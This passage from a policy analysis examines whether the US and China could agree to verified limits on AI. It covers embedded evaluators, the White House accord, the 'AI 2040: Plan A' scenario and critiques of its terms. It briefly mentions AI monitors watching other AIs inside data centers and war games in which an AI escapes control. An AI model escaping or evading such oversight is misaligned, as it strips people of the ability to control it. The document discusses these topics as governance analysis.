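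OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the commitments it made at the White House and did not mention Altman's broader pledge. The agreements may be a first step toward that pledge or a retreat from it.

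Several proposed checks rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and a dispute at OpenAI in October bears on whether they would work. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that the company fired three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, that fear matters for these checks, and staff are unlikely to be more forthcoming with inspectors from a rival state.

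Evaluators need more than access to have influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or if their findings have little effect on decisions about development. It proposes that companies make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove in public. Under the current promises, a company that receives a bad report can still continue development.

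### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. On 3 December, administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

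The accord covers companies that had made no promise about embedded evaluators, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies meet its deadlines. But each company hires its own auditor and sets up its own controls. The milestones don't limit what anyone may train or let one signatory check another, so a company would have to rely on its competitors' announcements to know whether they were keeping their word.

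The accord also leaves out Chinese companies, so it can't resolve the objection that China would not stop, which Vance raised in 2025 and Bessent in 2026.

### What each measure asked for

| Measure | What a party would expose or give up | Who would receive it | Response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Where the chips are | The US government | Beijing objected to tracking; Congress moved toward requiring it |
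| US–China dialogue | Views on risks and benefits | The rival government | Both accepted |
| Incident channel | News of its own accidents, when it chooses | The rival government | Both agreed to create it |
| Exchange of testing methods | How it tests models | The rival government | Bessent expected it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Some uses of AI in war | Nobody checks | The presidents agreed orally, according to Bessent |
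| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, staff and training methods | Evaluators the company chooses | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has begun with less access |
| White House accord | Some control over internal procedures | An auditor the company hires | Six companies set dates |
| A pause or slowdown | Speed, and perhaps its lead | Rivals would benefit | Amodei called for a slower pace; Trump and Bessent refused |

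Companies and governments have revealed a good deal to outsiders they choose but very little to rivals. Anthropic opened its internal work to METR, while the US and Chinese governments have promised each other only to exchange views and warnings, which each can word as it likes. The measures that worked also let each company or government decide how to respond, since no outsider can order a company to stop after a bad evaluation or a government to act on an alert.

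This is consistent with the view that rivals' acceptance is hard to win, and it suggests that who inspects matters more than the amount of information. It doesn't show that rivals would refuse a fair exchange, because none of the measures in the table offered two governments equal access to each other's data centers using equipment both had designed. Trump's refusal to slow down or open up to China comes closest to a rejection of such a deal, but eight weeks later he was promising joint guardrails.

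### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

On a more hopeful reading, the early steps are supposed to be small. War on the Rocks calls the dialogue and the incident channel confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental conflict, and argues that they should not be judged as arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union started with a telegraph hotline in 1963 and accepted verified limits later.

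Experience with a limited check seems to have made a deeper one acceptable at Anthropic. METR spent a year reviewing the company's risk reports before it received employee-like access, and Anthropic gives more freedom to evaluators it already knows than to new ones. But METR is a nonprofit, not a competitor, and a good working relationship with it doesn't remove a company's reasons for keeping its methods from rivals.

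An incident channel could also give governments evidence about each other's honesty. Some accidents become public anyway, often because the victim reports them. Government X could then check whether government Y had already warned it. Suppose X thinks there is a 25% chance that Y is honest, that an honest Y would report 90% of its accidents, and that a dishonest Y would report 20%. If three independent accidents became public and Y had reported all of them, X should raise its estimate to about 97%. These numbers are illustrative, and a clever government would report the accidents that were going to become public and hide the rest, so X would learn very little.

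Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself and distract from their intended practical benefits.

The pace of diplomacy is a further problem. The first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline, and each side checked them with its own satellites. American inspectors could not expect to live at a Soviet missile factory until 24 years after the hotline. Between May and November 2026, Washington and Beijing went from announcing a dialogue to promising guardrails they had not defined. That is quick for diplomacy, but X's lead over Y is only a few months.

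## Whether reliable checking would be enough for an agreement

If diplomacy moved faster, the instruments worked, and both governments believed the readings, each would know whether the other was keeping its promises. Either could still refuse to sign if it saw too little danger to justify slowing down, or if it disliked the position the deal would leave it in.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed attempt so far to describe a deal that both could accept. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo runs, released the year-by-year scenario in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) sums it up as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040, and in the scenario it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

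According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario assumes that the United States makes good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and may cheat. It therefore gives reasons why Beijing would agree but simply assumes that Washington would. Yet in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said, without much confidence, that the United States was probably the side less likely to want a deal.

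### What each government would give up and get

In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029. Training stops for about six months while engineers install monitoring. It then resumes in new data centers, and the governments raise the permitted level of capability together. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and go further only after researchers have solved alignment.

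The United States would give up its lead in algorithms. Companies in both countries would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, under a policy the plan calls total research transparency, but would keep model weights and customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China" and thinks it is one reason Beijing might accept. Like AI Frontiers, he assumes that Chinese intelligence already obtains much of this material. In return, the deal would lock in some of the US advantage in computing power.

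Each government would also let the other destroy its new data centers. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival's army could reach the sites without attacking the owner's territory. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both sides would race with far more of it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this race would be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent that, but carrying it out would badly damage both economies, so a government might break the deal in the belief that its rival would not dare.

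The plan would give both sides time. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that would let each country become confident in the safety of its AI without fearing that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

### How they would check, and what AI would do

Checking would start with the few chip makers. The two governments could put auditors in their factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would find existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of data centers. Astral Codex Ten gives the project's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them. Those chips would go to licensed sites that have monitoring equipment and that the other side could inspect.

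Kokotajlo would rather have companies publish logs of their research in near real time, for foreign governments, academics and competitors to read, than have government auditors visit. Auditors might mistake dangerous work for harmless alignment research, while a competitor would have the expertise and the motive to point out the danger.

As part of the checking, AIs from other companies and countries would watch what each AI did inside the data centers and refer anything suspicious to people. If governments refused to publish research, each could send its own AI inspector to the other's data centers on a sealed device that would be destroyed by the end of the visit. Kokotajlo says this technology doesn't really exist yet. The expert-level AIs would also do most of the alignment research under close control, so the plan includes a gradual handoff, with years for people to check the work.

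He also says that a deal could begin without any of this equipment. Inspectors could go to every data center tomorrow and confirm by touch that the chips were cold, and so not in use. But idle chips earn nothing, and the equipment would let them keep serving customers. Good tools would therefore reduce the income lost under a deal that willing governments could already make.

### A hidden project's chances

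The scenario includes a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, with about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million chips, or 0.25%. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, one of the plan's co-authors gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert project could divert about 0.5%. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project behind the plan expects a cheater to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even with the 1.5% that inspectors might fail to find.

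The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the scenario's hidden project stays undetected and moves fast enough to win. The co-author estimates a risk of about 20% that some covert project overtakes the others or comes close enough to force them to act. These are judgments based on a model, and *additional research for plan a* says that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

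Kokotajlo has a useful reply to people who find the estimates too low. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, today's leading companies, with vastly more chips, could get there in a few months. Anyone who fears hidden projects that much should also fear the present race. However, a deal slows the open projects and leaves the hidden one unrestrained, and published research would help the hidden project too. The governments would have to move fast enough to stay ahead of a rival they couldn't see.

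One reader of the project's blog objected that low odds of winning would not deter China from cheating, because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself and China could benefit from signing even if its cheating achieved nothing. The odds alone are indeed a weak guide to whether China would cheat. But the more China gained from the deal, the more it would lose if the United States caught it cheating and ended the deal.

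### When better detection reveals more secrets

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so more inspections would give more confidence in the ban but also more chances to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

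Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to argue that no instrument can decide how much doubt a government should accept. He considers a modest AI agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size without promising to stop any. Even here, he argues, solving one problem can make another worse:

- The records that would expose an undeclared run also show how fast a country can mobilize its chips, where it has bottlenecks, and which sites do military work.
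- Better AI analysis would catch more cheating, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, including records stored years earlier.
- The country under inspection would expect this and hand over less, which would leave the inspecting side with more doubt.
- Opponents of the deal would cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which would require more access.

A more powerful instrument could therefore leave the two sides further from an agreement. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes separating the answer about compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected country verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Network taps that send out only hashes are meant to do this. But nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile state, and no device can limit what an intelligence agency infers by combining the device's reports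 with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Daley adds that if the side in the lead expected a lasting advantage, it would have little reason to accept even this agreement, because giving its rival early warning would weaken its lead.

Plan A avoids much of this problem by publishing the secrets. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares it with two more secretive arrangements, using the co-author's rough personal estimates.

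| Arrangement | Progress in AI that would leak to hidden projects | Safety information that would reach the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their research | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish reports that both sides have agreed | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send only an occasional yes or no | 7% | Almost none |

Publishing would leave spies with less to steal, but only because the United States would already have given rivals the information. Washington would then object to the terms of the deal instead of fearing espionage, and better tools for checking compliance could not resolve that objection.

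### Whether any terms would suit both

This is Dave Friedman's main criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by machines. Even if the parties could reliably check whether someone broke a rule, they would still need a reason to keep accepting the rules as power shifts between them.

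The earlier illustrative example, in which a government valued a world it leads at 1, a shared world at 0.7 and a world its rival leads at 0.3, can show when he would be right. Suppose checking is now perfect, so neither side can cheat or steal anything, and the terms can range from an even split to a clear win for the leader. A government that sees grave danger puts the risk of extinction, as before, at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. A government that sees slight danger puts these risks at 5%, 10% and 1%.

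A leader that sees slight danger and thinks it would win a race 90% of the time values racing at 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.88. Since a deal has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, the leader needs terms worth at least 0.89. A follower that also sees slight danger but thinks it has an even chance of winning needs terms worth at least 0.62. Terms that gave the leader 0.89 would leave the follower with about 0.45, so no deal is possible. The table shows the least that each side would accept in four cases.

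| | Both think the leader has a 75% chance of winning | Leader thinks 90%, follower thinks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both see grave danger | Leader 0.45, follower 0.24: an even split works | Leader 0.51, follower 0.34: an even split works |
| Both see slight danger | Leader 0.79, follower 0.44: only terms that favor the leader work | Leader 0.89, follower 0.62: no terms work |

Friedman says that a common danger does not settle disputes over relative power. In this example, that is true when the danger looks slight, but when both sides see grave danger, an equal split satisfies them even if each is overconfident about the race.

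Kokotajlo describes the two governments as being close to the bottom right of the table. He thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, and that they probably won't want a deal while they hold both views. He expects the United States to take the danger more seriously, but to conclude from its lead that it can safely continue. He hopes that accidents will change minds, or that Beijing will realize it can't catch up with fewer chips.

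Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the risk and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to an international arrangement that exposed their research, constrained their military and reduced the Communist Party's control. In the example, they could value the shared world at half as much, 0.35, and still accept an even split if they saw grave danger, but they would refuse if they saw only slight danger.

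Two leaders who want an agreement might also be unable to carry it out. Friedman points out that private companies own most American data centers, that Congress controls funding, and that the Senate must consent to formal treaties. China can direct its companies more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about military work. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others in the chip supply chain would want something in return for cooperating.

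### A halt instead of a slowdown

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the text of a stricter agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research until developers could build superintelligence safely. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Verification is a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

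The two proposals would face different objections. Under Plan A, the United States would publish its methods but keep its advantage in chips, and AI would continue to improve. MIRI's agreement would not require companies to publish their methods, and nobody would have to judge a safety case until the halt ended. But governments would have to check for forbidden research, which is much harder to detect than a large training run, and both countries would give up the economic gains from better AI.

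Plan A expresses sympathy for a halt but doubts that it would last. It also favors continued development because a country that stops can't stay ahead of a hidden project. Kokotajlo says he might come to favor a halt if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades.

### What the plan's supporters reply

Kokotajlo answers the complaint about terms by saying that negotiators can change them. If Plan A is too generous to China, the United States can ask for a larger advantage in chips. This is a good reply in the three cases in the table where some workable set of terms exists, but not in the fourth, where none does.

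He argues that what is feasible can change quickly. The Trump administration opposed licensing AI but soon moved to restrict the release of Claude. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies in the Second World War despite years of earlier hostility, and while Soviet spies were working against the Manhattan Project. His team has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Players representing the United States and China have repeatedly agreed to shut down their data centers, but usually after an AI had escaped and it was too late. The players were not officials, and the team chose the starting conditions, so the games are weak evidence about real governments. But they suggest that governments could become willing to restrain AI before anyone has prepared the means to do it.

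Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to start, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because Beijing would take a proposal more seriously from a government that had already made a sacrifice. He suggests, for example, letting companies use at most 20% of their computing power for research and training. He thinks this would also slow China, since much Chinese progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, the first step would not need another country's consent.

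Zvi Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but he says that anyone who thinks America or China would never agree to it should work out an alternative. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't make the plan more likely. He also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks attempting it might persuade leaders to stop altogether. Friedman favors smaller steps, such as advance notifications, limited access to declared civilian sites, and relief from export controls in return for compliance.

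### Which refusals better tools could remove

A government might refuse a deal for several reasons, and better instruments would help with only some of them.

| Reason for refusing | What could remove it | Conduct that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that the rival will cheat | Better detection, as long as dangerous AI needs many chips | The government pays for verification research and accepts mutual inspections once they work |
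| Fear of espionage | Checks that reveal less, though some leakage would remain | It accepts narrow checks and refuses broad ones |
| Doubt about the danger | Evidence about AI, such as accidents or failed tests | It leaves its own companies free even where no rival is involved |
| Dispute over relative power | Different terms or side payments | It bargains over chips and who leads, and turns down tools that it admits are reliable |

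Officials' statements are weak evidence of their motives, because doubts about verification sound more respectable than a wish to win. When US officials say that China would not pause, they could be describing a real fear or excusing a decision they made for other reasons. A conditional offer would help show which. If fear of Chinese cheating were the only obstacle, Washington could promise to accept a limit as soon as Beijing accepted the same limit with agreed checks. Washington would lose little if Beijing refused, so if it wouldn't make the offer, it probably has another objection.

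The two sides could also agree on a standard before engineers build the tool, such as how large an undeclared training run it must detect and how quickly. If a government raised the standard each time the engineers met it, its doubts would probably be political. Daley recommends joint testing before negotiating positions harden. He notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban later used, and that AI would need much shorter cycles. A basic demonstration of a network tap would be cheap, so refusing to take part would be informative.

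A deal could fail even if both sides wanted it. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has left China unable to locate all its chips. Beijing could then offer in good faith to declare everything and still fail to convince Washington. He argues that China's ability to find its own chips matters more for a deal than the United States' ability to find them.

The plan seems to treat politics as a bigger threat than cheating. It gives a roughly 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years, compared with the co-author's 20% for a threatening covert project. A war over Taiwan or a new president could end the deal even if no one broke the rules. The plan also describes itself as unlikely to happen, and Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%.

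Better checking tools would also work only for a limited time. If researchers learned to train dangerous AI on a small number of chips, neither government could rule out a secret project by the other. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the deal would then hold only if each government thought the technology too dangerous to use, even if its rival might be using it in secret.
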